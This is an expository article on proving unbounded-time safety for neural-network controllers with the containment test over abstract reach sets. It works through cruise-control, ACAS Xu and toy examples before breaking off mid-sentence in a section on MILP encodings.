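# The containment test in unbounded-time safety proofs for learned controllers

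## What is being proved when a learned controller is called safe for all time?

A controller is a rule that takes in measurements from a physical system and chooses what the system does next. Thermostats and autopilots are controllers. Engineers traditionally write such rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, a computer finds the rule by trial and error. It runs the system many times, usually in simulation, and adjusts the rule to increase a numerical reward for good behaviour. The result is often a neural network, a formula with thousands of tuned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers how the controller will act in every situation.

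Reward measures how well the controller does its job. Safety is a separate requirement that certain things never happen. Formal verification tries to prove this mathematically for a model of the system, whereas testing provides a record of good behaviour. In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021) describe their method as the first to do this for neural networks controlling dynamical systems that run for unlimited time.

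### The closed loop

The *state* of a system is a list of numbers that captures everything in the model that matters for its future, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. Time advances in steps. At each step the controller receives some measurements of the state and picks an action, and the system moves to a new state. Bacci and colleagues write this as

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, a_t) + c_t, \qquad a_t = \sigma(g(x_{t-1}) + d_{t-1}).$$

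Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $f$ is the physics, $g$ gives the sensor readings, and $\sigma$ is the controller, which turns readings into an action $a_t$. The *disturbances* $c$ and $d$ are errors in the state and the readings, respectively, that the controller doesn't choose. Each can take any value in a fixed set, such as distance errors of up to 5 cm in either direction.

Combining the two equations gives the *closed loop*, a single rule $F$ that includes the controller and maps each state $x$ to the set $F(x)$ of its possible next states. It is a set because the disturbances can vary. The rule depends only on the current state, not on earlier states or the time, so whatever can follow a given state at step 3 can also follow it at step 3 million. Every proof of unbounded safety below relies on this.

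The system starts in the *initial set* $X_0$ and must never enter the *bad set* $B$. A *trajectory* is an infinite sequence of states that begins in $X_0$ and follows $F$ from each state to the next. The *reach set* contains the states that trajectories visit, either at one particular step or over all steps.

The closed loop is *safe* if no trajectory, however improbable, ever enters $B$. Bacci and colleagues train their networks using probability distributions over starting states and disturbances, but for verification they keep only the sets of possible values, so a crash that requires a one-in-a-billion run of sensor errors still makes the system unsafe. The proof does not cover errors larger than the model allows.

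Safety in this sense is also narrower than good behaviour. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never enter the conference room while the room is busy and must visit the break room at some point. Only the first is a safety requirement, and a robot that stood still in the storage room for ever would satisfy it.

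### Adaptive cruise control

Bacci and colleagues use a running example of two cars travelling in a straight line. The lead car drives at a constant 28 m/s, about 100 km/h. A neural network controls the car behind, and every 0.1 s it chooses to brake or accelerate at 1 m/s². The network receives the distance between the cars and its own car's speed, either exactly or with an error of up to 0.05 in each. The bad set is every state in which the distance is zero or less.

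Their model stores a position, a speed and an acceleration for each car. A smaller version with two numbers, the gap $h$ in metres and the following car's speed $v$ in metres per second, is enough to reason with by hand:

$$h' = h + 0.1\,(28 - v), \qquad v' = v + 0.1\,a, \qquad a \in \{-1, +1\}, \qquad B = \{h \le 0\}.$$

The prime marks the value one step later. (Storing the acceleration as part of the state delays the effect of an action slightly; the small version ignores this.)

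Suppose the gap is 8 m and the following car is doing 32 m/s. It has not crashed, so the state is outside $B$. But even with uninterrupted braking, the car takes 40 steps to slow to 28 m/s and gains 8.2 m on the lead car in that time, so it will crash whatever the network outputs. The bad set $B$ contains only the crash states. A safety proof must also keep the system out of states where a crash has become unavoidable, even though nobody has listed them.

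As Bacci and colleagues point out, a controller that always brakes is safe if it starts from a reasonable state. It is also useless, so one of their two reward functions penalises the network for straying from a target distance. Training therefore draws the car towards the lead car, and the proof must show that the two never collide.

### A thousand steps, and the steps after

Training happens in *episodes*, runs that each start afresh and end within a fixed time. In the cruise-control study, an episode lasted at most 1,000 steps, or 100 s. The simpler reward gave one point for each step without a crash. With that reward, Bacci and colleagues tried to verify a network only if it averaged the full 1,000 points with random exploration switched off, which meant it had not crashed in any of those episodes.

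That record is weaker than it looks, partly because it covers so few cases. There are infinitely many starting states and sequences of disturbances, and a test samples a handful. Searching for failures by simulation is still worth doing, because a single finite list of states that ends in $B$ shows that a system is unsafe, though no list of crash-free runs can show that it is safe. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which covers an annual friendly competition between verifiers, describes a tool called CORA that uses simulation in this way. CORA first simulates random runs to look for violations, and if it finds none, it turns to reachability analysis, which computes with whole sets of states at once.

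Reachability analysis can cover the missing cases, but usually only up to a time limit. *Closing the Loop* (2026) formally defines a neural feedback system with a time horizon $T$, and the system evolves for only $T$ steps. The competition also has a cruise-control benchmark, with different dynamics from the one above. The lead car suddenly slows down, and the task is to determine whether the following car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 s. The control period is 0.1 s, so the controller makes 50 decisions in that time. A positive answer proves safety for every starting state in the given region, but only for those 5 s.

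A controller can run safely for thousands of steps before it fails. In the small model, this can happen with a crude rule that ignores the gap, braking at 28 m/s or more and accelerating otherwise. Suppose the car starts with a gap between 10 and 20 m and a speed between 27 and 28 m/s, with no disturbances. From a gap of 10 m and a speed of 27.98 m/s, it accelerates to 28.08 m/s, brakes to 27.98 m/s, and keeps alternating between the two. Its average speed is 28.03 m/s, so it gains 3 cm on the lead car every second. The gap is still 7 m after 1,000 steps, but the cars touch at step 3,334, about five and a half minutes in.

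No trajectory that starts in that region loses much more than 5 m in the first 100 s, so a verifier with a horizon of 1,000 steps would declare the rule safe. *Bounded-time* safety means that no trajectory enters $B$ during the first $T$ steps, and *unbounded-time* safety means that no trajectory ever enters $B$. The crude rule has bounded-time safety for $T = 1000$ but not unbounded-time safety.

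Raising $T$ takes more computation and still leaves everything after the new $T$ unproved. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) reports that automated tools for such closed loops usually give bounded guarantees, and that their performance drops quickly as horizons grow. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, concludes that tools of this kind cannot give unbounded guarantees because approximation errors compound from step to step. That conclusion is too strong for set-based computation in general, since Bacci and colleagues also propagate approximate sets one step at a time and obtain unbounded proofs for some of their trained networks.

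Bacci and colleagues also see a use for the unbounded question in machine learning. If a network was trained only on the first 1,000 steps, what it learned may not hold at later steps, and a proof for all time shows that it still holds.

### Sets that are too large on purpose

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one verifier, explains that computing the exact set of next states is in general intractable for nonlinear physics and neural-network controllers. Verifiers instead compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that is simple to describe and certain to contain every true next state.

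The true reach set may have an irregular shape, but a rectangle drawn around it contains all of it. If the rectangle doesn't overlap the bad set, neither does the reach set, so the proof doesn't need the reach set's exact outline. If the rectangle does overlap the bad set, the test is inconclusive, because the overlap may or may not contain reachable states. An overlap that contains none is called a *spurious alarm*.

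When Bacci and colleagues tried to verify a cruise-control network, the rectangles they used to enclose its possible states grew until they included a gap of zero. A better-fitting shape for the same network excluded the unsafe states and led to a proof of safety. *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Bacci, 2021) explains that, in general, over-approximation can leave us unsure whether a system is unsafe, but a finding that it is safe is certain.

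Step by step, the verifier begins with the initial set $X_0$ and computes

$$X_{t+1} = \mathrm{post}(X_t), \qquad \mathrm{post}(X_t) \supseteq F(X_t),$$

where $F(X_t)$ is the set of all states that can follow a state in $X_t$. The computation called post is the *post operator*, and its one obligation is to miss no true successor. It may add false ones. Each $X_t$ is then an *abstract reach set*: it contains every state reachable at step $t$, and possibly others.

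These sets alone don't prove safety for all time. If $X_0$ to $X_{1000}$ all avoid $B$, the system is safe for 1,000 steps, but as with the crude rule, a slow drift could still take it into $B$ later. Proving safety for all time also requires a set that trajectories cannot leave.

### Safe invariants

An *invariant*, in the sense that matters here, is a set of states that contains the initial set and that no step of the closed loop leaves. If it also avoids the bad set, it is a safe invariant. For a candidate set $S$ there are three conditions to check:

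1. $X_0 \subseteq S$: every initial state is in $S$.
2. $F(S) \subseteq S$: from every state in $S$, every possible next state is in $S$ again.
3. $S \cap B = \emptyset$: no state in $S$ is bad.

Together, the three conditions prove safety for all time. By the first, a trajectory starts in $S$. By the second, a trajectory in $S$ is still in $S$ one step later, so it never leaves. By the third, it never meets $B$. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, state the same conditions in logical form. They call such a set an inductive invariant and use "invariant" alone for any property that holds at all reachable states, whether or not it is closed under further steps.

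Suppose we change one number in the crude rule, so that the car brakes at 27.9 m/s or more and accelerates below that. Let $S$ be the set of states with a positive gap and a speed of at most 28 m/s. $S$ contains the starting region and no crash states. For the second condition, a car below 27.9 m/s accelerates by 0.1 m/s and stays below 28, while a car between 27.9 and 28 brakes to 27.9 or less, so the speed is still at most 28 m/s. A car that is no faster than the lead car cannot close in on it, so a positive gap stays positive. All three conditions hold, so the new rule is safe for all time.

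The check applied a single step of the dynamics to every state in $S$. It didn't require following a trajectory or knowing which states the car really visits. Most of $S$ is irrelevant, including states with gaps of 10 km or cars standing still. With the original threshold, the same set fails the second condition because a car at 27.98 m/s accelerates to 28.08 m/s, which is outside the set. The failure of one candidate set doesn't show that a system is unsafe, since another set might have worked. For the original rule, no set works because the car does crash.

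The second condition is the demanding one. It fails if $S$ is the set of all states with a positive gap, meaning every state that isn't a crash. Under the new rule, the gap stays positive forever from any start in the region, so this set contains every reachable state. But it also contains a car 1 m behind the lead car at 36 m/s, and two steps later that car has crashed, even though it brakes. The set therefore isn't an invariant in the required sense. Zhou and Tripakis also describe this condition as often the hardest to check, and with a neural network in the loop, the check has to account for the network's choice at every state in $S$.

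Every safe system has a safe invariant. The full reach set is one, because it contains the initial states, nothing reachable leads out of it, and it avoids $B$ by assumption. But usually nobody can write that set down, so a verifier has to find a larger one that still avoids $B$ and is simple enough to compute with. A person can quickly guess such a set for a rule with one threshold. For a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, Bacci and colleagues accumulate abstract reach sets and check at every step whether the newest one lies inside the union of the earlier ones.

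## Why does containment in earlier sets prove safety for ever?

When the newest abstract reach set lies inside the union of the earlier ones, the verifier has already computed the successors of every state in it, so the closed loop can reach no new states from there.

### The procedure

The method of Bacci and colleagues starts from an initial set $X_0$ that avoids $B$ and repeats these steps for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$:

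1. Compute $X_k = \mathrm{post}(X_{k-1})$.
2. If $X_k$ meets $B$, stop with "inconclusive".
3. If $X_k \subseteq X_0 \cup \dots \cup X_{k-1}$, stop with "safe".
4. Otherwise, go on to the next $k$.

Step 3 is the containment test. The procedure has no "unsafe" verdict, because an overlap between $X_k$ and $B$ may be a false alarm. It is also not guaranteed to stop, because the sets may keep covering new states for ever without touching $B$, as Bacci and colleagues acknowledge.

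### The proof

Suppose the procedure stops with "safe" at step $k$, and let $U = X_0 \cup \dots \cup X_{k-1}$. We want to show that $U$ is a safe invariant. It contains the initial states because $X_0$ is one of its parts. It avoids $B$ because the procedure would have stopped earlier if any of its parts had met $B$. We still have to show that no step of the closed loop leaves $U$.

Take any state $x$ in $U$. It lies in some $X_i$ with $i \le k-1$. The post operator misses no true successor, so every state that can follow $x$ lies in $\mathrm{post}(X_i) = X_{i+1}$. If $i$ is less than $k-1$, then $X_{i+1}$ is itself one of the parts of $U$. If $i$ equals $k-1$, then $X_{i+1}$ is $X_k$, which lies inside $U$ because the containment test passed. In one line,

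$$F(U) = \bigcup_{i=0}^{k-1} F(X_i) \subseteq X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_k \subseteq U.$$

So $U$ is a safe invariant, and the system is safe for all time.

If the test passes at $k = 10$, a trajectory's state at step 10 lies in $X_{10}$ and therefore also in some earlier set, perhaps $X_3$. Its successor at step 11 then lies in $X_4$, the one after that in $X_5$, and so on until the trajectory reaches $X_{10}$ again. That state also lies in an earlier set, so the same argument repeats and the verifier never needs to compute $X_{11}$.

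The proof above requires only that the post operator's output include every true successor, even after rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. The operator need not be *monotone*, so $X \subseteq Y$ need not imply $\mathrm{post}(X) \subseteq \mathrm{post}(Y)$. Monotonicity would be needed to argue that once $X_k$ lies inside $U$, all later abstract reach sets do too. The proof doesn't need that argument because it follows true states instead of the sets that the verifier would have computed next.

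This matters because practical post operators can easily fail to be monotone. For nonlinear physics, Bacci and colleagues cut the range of inputs into intervals and bound the output on each, cutting further until the output intervals are narrow enough. Suppose the function is $x - x^2$, and the verifier bounds $x$ and $x^2$ separately and cuts an interval in half only if the output is wider than 1.8. For inputs in $[0, 1]$, the first bound is $[-1, 1]$, so the verifier cuts at 0.5, and the two halves together give $[-0.5, 0.75]$. For inputs in $[0, 0.9]$, the first bound is $[-0.81, 0.9]$, which is narrow enough to keep, so the smaller input range ends up with the larger output range. Both output ranges still contain all the true values, which lie between 0 and 0.25, so either is good enough for the proof.

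### A proof in one step

Consider a system whose state is a single number:

$$x' = 0.5x + c, \qquad c \in [-0.1, 0.1], \qquad X_0 = [-1, 2], \qquad B = \{x \ge 3\}.$$

Halving $X_0$ gives $[-0.5, 1]$, and the disturbance widens the interval by 0.1 at each end, so $X_1 = [-0.6, 1.1]$. This set avoids $B$. It also lies inside $X_0$, so the containment test passes at $k = 1$ and the invariant $U$ is $X_0$.

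A single application of post covers every future step and every possible sequence of disturbances, including the one that pushes upwards by 0.1 each time. From a start at 2, that sequence takes the state to 1.1, 0.65 and 0.425, and then on towards 0.2. In the long run, true states end up in or near the interval $[-0.2, 0.2]$. The invariant is more than seven times as wide as this interval, but safety only requires that it stop short of 3, which it does.

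Suppose the verifier continues and a very loose post operator returns $X_2 = [-5, 5]$. This set is valid, since the true successors of $X_1$ lie in $[-0.4, 0.65]$, but it overlaps the bad set. The verdict from $k = 1$ still holds, because every state in $X_1$ is also in $X_0$, and all successors of $X_0$ lie in $X_1$.

Looseness before the test has passed can prevent a proof. If post had returned $[-0.6, 3.1]$ for $X_1$, the procedure would have stopped with an inconclusive result. Even with an exact post operator, the procedure can run for ever on the same safe system if the starting interval is smaller.

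### Comparing with one earlier set or with all of them

Some verifiers use a stricter test. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, present ReachECO, a method that changes a controller's actions in the regions where verification fails and then verifies it again. ReachECO stops with a proof for all time when

$$X_{k+1} \subseteq X_k,$$

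where each $X_k$ is a union of boxes. The newest set has to fit inside its immediate predecessor, so we can call this the *consecutive test*. Whenever it passes, the containment test passes as well, because the predecessor is one of the earlier sets. The reverse isn't true.

For $x' = -x$ with $X_0 = [1, 2]$ and the same bad set as before, the next set is $X_1 = [-2, -1]$. It shares no state with $X_0$, so neither test passes at $k = 1$. The next set, $X_2 = [1, 2]$, equals $X_0$, so the containment test passes at $k = 2$ with the invariant $[-2, -1] \cup [1, 2]$. The consecutive test compares $X_2$ only with $X_1$ and fails. It also fails at every later step, because the sets keep alternating between these two intervals.

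Something similar can happen with a controller that has no neutral action. Bacci and colleagues start the following car at exactly 36 m/s when they verify their cruise-control networks. In the small model with two numbers, every step changes the speed by exactly 0.1 m/s, up or down. The speed therefore differs from 36 by an even number of tenths after an even number of steps and by an odd number after an odd number of steps, so two consecutive reach sets never share a state. If the abstract reach sets keep these speeds apart, the consecutive test cannot pass, however safe the network is. The containment test can still pass because it also compares the newest set with those from two, four or six steps earlier. A coarser abstraction that fills in the whole range between the lowest and highest speed would remove this obstacle to the consecutive test.

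The consecutive test is stricter than the containment test, but it gives more information when it passes. It shows that the state stays in $X_k$ from step $k$ onwards, whereas the containment test shows only that the state stays in $U$. In both cases the safe invariant still includes the earlier sets, because $X_k$ need not contain the initial states. The consecutive test also takes less computation, because it compares against only one set.

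The containment test works well when the starting region is large. In their cruise-control study, Kresse and colleagues started from about 96% of the region from which a crash is avoidable, limited to cars that were closing in and within a fixed distance. All of their repaired controllers passed the test within the preset budget of 200 steps. If the budget runs out before the test passes and no set has met $B$, ReachECO still returns a bounded-time proof for that many steps.

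Their soundness proof doesn't need monotonicity either. It assumes that each computed set covers the true successors of the previous set. Once $X_{k+1}$ lies inside $X_k$, the proof can repeat that last step indefinitely.

### Dropping pieces that earlier sets already cover

An abstract reach set often consists of several pieces. Bacci and colleagues compute a separate convex piece for each action the network might take, for each case in the physics and for each piece of the previous set. The containment test, as stated so far, succeeds only at a step where all the pieces lie inside earlier sets.

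In his thesis, Bacci describes a verifier that computes the successors of individual pieces until every successor lies within the abstract states it has already visited. The verifier can drop a piece that lies inside earlier sets, because it has already computed that piece's successors or will compute them anyway. It then continues from the remaining pieces and reports "safe" when none are left.

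Return to $x' = 0.5x + c$ and add a second starting piece, so that $X_0 = [-1, 2] \cup [-9, -8]$.

| Step | Successor of the piece $[-1, 2]$ | Successors of the piece $[-9, -8]$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[-0.6, 1.1]$, inside $X_0$, dropped | $[-4.6, -3.9]$, kept |
| 2 | | $[-2.4, -1.85]$, kept |
| 3 | | $[-1.3, -0.825]$, kept |
| 4 | | $[-0.75, -0.3125]$, inside $X_0$, dropped |

The procedure ends after four steps and five applications of post. Following both pieces through all four steps would have taken eight.

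The proof is almost the same. Let $V$ be the union of all the pieces that the verifier kept, including the initial ones. The verifier computed the successors of every kept piece, and each successor was either kept or already inside $V$, so no step from $V$ leaves it. If two new pieces are identical, a program could drop both because each lies inside the other, and then never compute the successors of either. To prevent this, the verifier should compare a new piece only with pieces it is keeping.

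With a monotone post operator, dropping covered pieces saves computation but doesn't change the verdict. Without monotonicity, it can also let a proof succeed where the whole-set version fails, because that version keeps computing successors for covered pieces, and a single loose result can extend outside $U$ or intersect $B$.

Kresse and colleagues also drop pieces in tasks where a vehicle has to reach a goal, because they stop following a trajectory once it has safely arrived. The proof then covers only the time until arrival, and they assume the vehicle stays safe afterwards.

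The containment test helps little with controllers that choose actions at random. Such a controller usually gives every action some probability, however small, and $F(x)$ has to include the result of each one. In cruise control, that includes accelerating at every step until the car crashes. Bacci considers it highly unlikely that a verifier will find an invariant in this setting, so he uses the containment test only for deterministic controllers. For random ones, he still checks whether new pieces lie inside earlier ones, but only to merge them and reduce their number while he computes an upper bound on the probability of failure within a limited number of steps.

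### When the rule changes with time

The proof reuses successors computed for one step at a later step, so it needs a closed loop whose rule doesn't depend on time.

Suppose the system above follows $x' = 0.5x + c$ for 100 steps and then switches to $x' = 2x$. If the verifier is given only the first rule, the containment test passes at $k = 1$. But a trajectory can be slightly above 0.2 at step 100 and above 3 four steps later.

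The bad set can also vary. *Closing the Loop* allows a different set of unsafe states at each step up to its time horizon. A bounded-time proof can handle this because it compares each abstract reach set with the bad set for that step. But containment in an earlier set no longer proves safety, because a state that was harmless at step 3 may be bad at step 50. A network that keeps learning after deployment raises the same problem, since each update produces a new closed loop. When ReachECO changes a controller, it recomputes the sets from the earliest step that the change could have affected.

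One remedy is to include a clock in the state, so that the rule for the pair (state, clock) no longer depends on time. The clock must repeat or stop, because a clock that counts upwards for ever takes a new value at every step, and then no set ever lies inside earlier ones. For a controller that follows a daily schedule, the clock can return to zero at midnight. For the system that switches rules after 100 steps, it can count to 100 and stay there. If a repeating clock starts from a single known value, consecutive sets always have different clock readings, so a test that compares only consecutive sets can never pass and the verifier has to compare with older sets.

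The other remedy is to treat the variation as a disturbance. If the rule changes from step to step but the next state always lies in some larger set $\hat F(x)$, the verifier can use $\hat F$ in place of $F$. The scalar example already does this with the disturbance $c$, which can vary in any way over time within $[-0.1, 0.1]$. However, $\hat F$ also allows sequences that the real system would never produce, and some of those may enter $B$.

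### When the controller remembers

Bacci limits his method to *memoryless* controllers, whose output depends only on the current state. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) studies a controller that is not memoryless, a neural-network version of ACAS Xu. It tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. For two aircraft at the same altitude, the system has five networks, and the previous advisory determines which of them runs next. While that network computes the next advisory, the aircraft is still following the current one.

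Two encounters can therefore have identical positions, headings and speeds but different futures. A verifier that compared only these values could find that the newest set of encounters lies inside earlier sets and wrongly conclude that nothing new can happen.

The containment test can wrongly pass if it ignores the controller's memory, as a toy system shows. The state is a number $x$, and the controller remembers one bit $m$. If $m = 0$, $x$ stays where it is and $m$ becomes 1. If $m = 1$, $x$ grows by 1 at every step. Initially $x$ is in $[1, 2]$ and $m = 0$, and the unsafe set is $B = \{x \ge 3\}$. After one step $x$ is still in $[1, 2]$, so a test on $x$ alone passes. After the next step $x$ can be 3, which is in $B$.

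Making the memory part of the state fixes this problem. In the toy system, $X_1$ then consists of the states with $x$ in $[1, 2]$ and $m = 1$, while every state in $X_0$ has $m = 0$. The containment test therefore fails, the procedure continues, and $X_2$ intersects the bad set.

Clavière and colleagues do this for ACAS Xu. Each piece of their abstract reach sets combines a box of positions, headings and speeds with one exact advisory. They limit the number of pieces by merging nearby ones, but only those with the same advisory, so they can't guarantee fewer than five pieces, one per advisory. Delays can also be handled by adding an entry to the state. Even a memoryless controller needs one if its last command hasn't taken effect yet. In the full cruise-control model, this entry is the stored acceleration.

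A verifier can also leave the memory out, provided post allows for every value the memory might have. In the toy system, $x$ would be followed by either $x$ or $x + 1$, and the first computed set would already intersect $B$. This approach is sound but coarse. The false proof came from a post operator that covered only one of the two cases.

Clavière and colleagues don't use containment. An encounter ends once the aircraft are more than 8,000 feet apart, and they expect this to take at most 20 seconds, so they follow the sets until every piece has reached that distance. In about 12 days of computation, they proved safety until the end of the encounter for 90.3% of the possible initial states.

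### Between control instants

A controller acts at separate instants, but the physical system keeps moving between them. Many models leave out that motion. The rule in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), for instance, maps a state and an action to the state a time $\delta$ later. If the verifier checks only those states against $B$, its proof covers only those instants.

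In the ACAS Xu study, the aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, and a collision means coming within 500 feet of each other. When they fly head-on, the gap closes by 1,300 feet between one advisory and the next. The other aircraft can therefore be 650 feet ahead at one instant and 650 feet behind at the next, outside the collision circle both times, even though the two have flown straight through each other. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis of the system by Julian and Kochenderfer for looking only at separate instants.

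The remedy is to compute two sets at each step, which Kresse and colleagues call Post and Tube. Post contains the states possible at the next control instant, and Tube contains all the states the system can pass through on the way there. The verifier checks the tubes against $B$ and uses only the Post sets for the containment test. The proof still works because at every control instant the state lies in some $X_i$ that belongs to $U$. Until the next instant it stays in the tube from that $X_i$, which the verifier has already checked.

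A single box around a whole second of curved flight includes a lot of space the aircraft never enters, so Clavière and colleagues split each second into ten shorter intervals and enclose each one separately. Kresse and colleagues also start with ten segments per control period, but use a hundred where a tube appears to touch the bad set.

A cruder remedy is to enlarge the bad set and still check only the control instants. Every moment is at most half a second from an advisory, and in half a second the distance between the aircraft changes by at most 650 feet. So if they are never within 1,150 feet of each other at an advisory, they are never within 500 feet at any time. For ACAS Xu this margin would probably cause many spurious alarms. For cruise control the margin can be tiny, because with a control period of 0.1 s and braking at 1 m/s², the gap between the cars dips only about a millimetre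 below the straight line joining its values at successive control instants.

### When the model leaves something out

The proof is about $F$, and it applies to a real vehicle only if $F(x)$ contains everything the vehicle can do from state $x$. Bacci and colleagues therefore certify a controller as safe with respect to a model. The 2021 tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control* notes that the models engineers use for design usually differ from the systems they deploy.

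The ACAS Xu study has several such gaps. Its model assumes that the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed and never tries to avoid a collision, so the proof no longer applies if that aircraft turns. The model also assumes that both speeds are known exactly and that a new turn rate takes effect at once. Clavière and colleagues describe this last assumption as not quite realistic, though common in models of this kind.

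As with variation in time, the remedy is to make the set of possible successors larger. The verifier could let the other aircraft's turn rate take any value in some range. In the small cruise-control model, the gap changes as if the following car kept a constant speed throughout each step. In fact the car accelerates or brakes at 1 m/s² during that time, which puts the gap off by 5 mm:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.1^2 = 0.005 \text{ m}.$$

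Adding a disturbance of up to 5 mm to the gap in either direction covers this error. But the verifier then has to allow for a 5 mm error in the same direction at every step, which adds up to 5 cm per second unless the controller corrects for it. Each such addition enlarges the abstract reach sets and makes a proof harder to find.

A finished proof sometimes also holds for larger disturbances than it assumed. In the scalar example, the invariant $[-1, 2]$ was found for disturbances of up to 0.1. With disturbances of up to 0.5, the successors of that interval fill $[-1, 1.5]$, which still lies inside $[-1, 2]$. The same invariant therefore proves safety for disturbances five times as large, and checking this takes one more application of post.

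An invariant also offers some protection if the real system briefly does something the model rules out, such as when a gust of wind pushes the state further than any modelled disturbance could. If the state lands inside $U$, the guarantee holds again from that moment, because the proof applies to every state in $U$ regardless of how the system got there. The proof doesn't cover what happens from states outside $U$, so an operator could have a monitor check whether the measured state is in $U$ while the system runs, allowing for measurement error. Clavière and colleagues propose a similar monitor for the encounters they couldn't prove safe, which would recognise such an encounter when it begins and hand over to a more robust controller.

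## How are the reach sets computed with a neural network in the loop?

The containment proof relies on a post operator that includes every true successor. With a neural network in the loop, the operator must cover every output the network could produce on infinitely many states at once. Bacci and colleagues do this by formulating each bound of the new set as an optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

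### Bounds in a fixed list of directions

In the small cruise-control model, a state is a pair $(h, v)$ of gap and speed. A direction is a pair of weights. The direction $(1, 0)$ picks out the gap, $(0, -1)$ picks out minus the speed, and $(1, 0.1)$ gives the gap plus a tenth of the speed. The value of a state $x$ in a direction $\delta$ is the weighted sum $\langle \delta, x \rangle$, and the largest value over a whole set $X$ is its *support function*:

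$$\rho_X(\delta) = \sup\{\langle \delta, x \rangle : x \in X\}.$$

A *template* is a fixed list of directions. The tightest *template polyhedron* around $X$ is the set of states $x$ that satisfy $\langle \delta, x \rangle \le \rho_X(\delta)$ for each $\delta$ in the list. Its sides face only in the listed directions, so a computer can store it as one number per direction.

Upper and lower limits on $h$ and $v$ give a rectangle. Adding limits on $h + v$ and $h - v$ gives an octagon. A template can also leave directions out. With $(-1, 0)$ alone, the polyhedron limits only how small the gap can be. Bacci and colleagues choose their templates by hand for each system, and whether the procedure terminates often depends on that choice.

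### One application of the post operator

The verifier works through every combination of a convex piece $P$ of the current set, an action $a$ and a case $f_i$ of the physics. A bouncing ball, for instance, follows one rule in the air and another when it hits the ground. For each combination and each template direction $\delta$, the verifier solves

$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise} \quad & \langle \delta, x' \rangle \\ \text{subject to} \quad & x \in P, \quad x \in \mathrm{dom}(f_i), \quad \sigma(g(x) + d) = a, \\ & x' = f_i(x, a) + c, \quad c \in C, \quad d \in D. \end{aligned}$$

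Here $\mathrm{dom}(f_i)$ is the region where that case of the physics applies, and $C$ and $D$ are the sets of possible disturbances. The solver looks for the state and disturbances that push the next state $x'$ as far as possible in direction $\delta$, among those for which the network chooses action $a$. The maximum is the new bound in that direction. The bounds for all directions describe one new piece, and the union of the new pieces is the next abstract reach set. If the network never chooses $a$ in $P$, the problem has no solution and that combination adds no piece.

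For their cruise-control system, with two actions, one case and a template of eight directions, this makes 16 optimisation problems per piece and step.

For example, a toy network might compute a braking score of $\max(v - 28, 0)$ and a constant accelerating score of 0.5, and pick the action with the higher score, so that it brakes above 28.5 m/s. A piece might cover gaps $h$ from 10 to 12 m and speeds $v$ from 28 to 29 m/s, with a template that bounds both variables from above and below.

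| Action | Speeds at which the network chooses it | New gap (m) | New speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 28 to 28.5 | 9.95 to 12 | 28.1 to 28.6 |
| Brake | 28.5 to 29 | 9.9 to 11.95 | 28.4 to 28.9 |

Computing each row requires solving four optimisation problems. For example, the smallest gap after braking comes from a car that starts 10 m behind the car ahead at 29 m/s and closes the gap by 10 cm. A state at exactly 28.5 m/s counts in both rows, because the two actions' scores are equal there and the constraint requires only that no other action scores higher. The result therefore holds however the real controller breaks ties.

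### A neuron as a set of inequalities

Linear physics, polyhedral disturbance sets and the comparison of output scores all translate directly into linear equations and inequalities, but the neurons in the hidden layers don't. Each neuron computes a weighted sum $u$ of its inputs and outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(u, 0)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

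Bacci and colleagues handle this with a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable $z$ for its output and a variable $s$ that must be 0 or 1. With a large constant $M$, the constraints are

$$0 \le z - u \le M s, \qquad 0 \le z \le M(1 - s).$$

Suppose $M = 10$ and the neuron's input is $u = 2$. With $s = 0$, the left-hand constraint forces $z = 2$, which the right-hand one allows. With $s = 1$, the right-hand constraint forces $z = 0$, and the left-hand one then requires $0 \le -2$, which is false. So the only solution is $z = 2$.

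If the input is $u = -2$, then $s = 0$ forces $z = -2$, which violates the right-hand constraint because outputs can't be negative. With $s = 1$ the output is $z = 0$, and the left-hand constraint holds because $0 \le 2 \le 10$, so $z = 0$ is the only solution. In both cases the inequalities reproduce the ReLU exactly, and $s = 1$ means that the neuron is off.

A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons needs 128 of these on-off variables, which have about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ combinations. A solver avoids trying most of them. It lets the on-off variables take fractional values to get an upper bound quickly, fixes them one at a time, and abandons any branch whose upper bound is no better than a solution it already has. But the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

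*Closing the Loop* reports that solvers built on MILP encodings don't scale to large networks and can handle only activation functions that the encoding can express exactly. It tests two of these solvers, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify, on 12 problems from the 2025 edition of the verifiers' competition. They support four of the problems, and seven of the other eight have controllers that don't use ReLU.

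### Non-linear physics as a lookup table

Some systems have equations that a list of linear constraints cannot express exactly. In the cart-pole problem, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. The accelerations depend on the pole's angle and angular velocity through trigonometric functions.

Bacci and colleagues keep the linear equations exact and replace the others with a table. They put a box around the variables that appear in the non-linear equations and cut it into $\kappa$ cells. For each cell, interval arithmetic gives a range that contains every possible output. If $[\underline{\xi}_i, \overline{\xi}_i]$ are the inputs in cell $i$ and $[\underline{\pi}_i, \overline{\pi}_i]$ the outputs, the MILP gets one more on-off variable $\zeta_i$ per cell and the constraints

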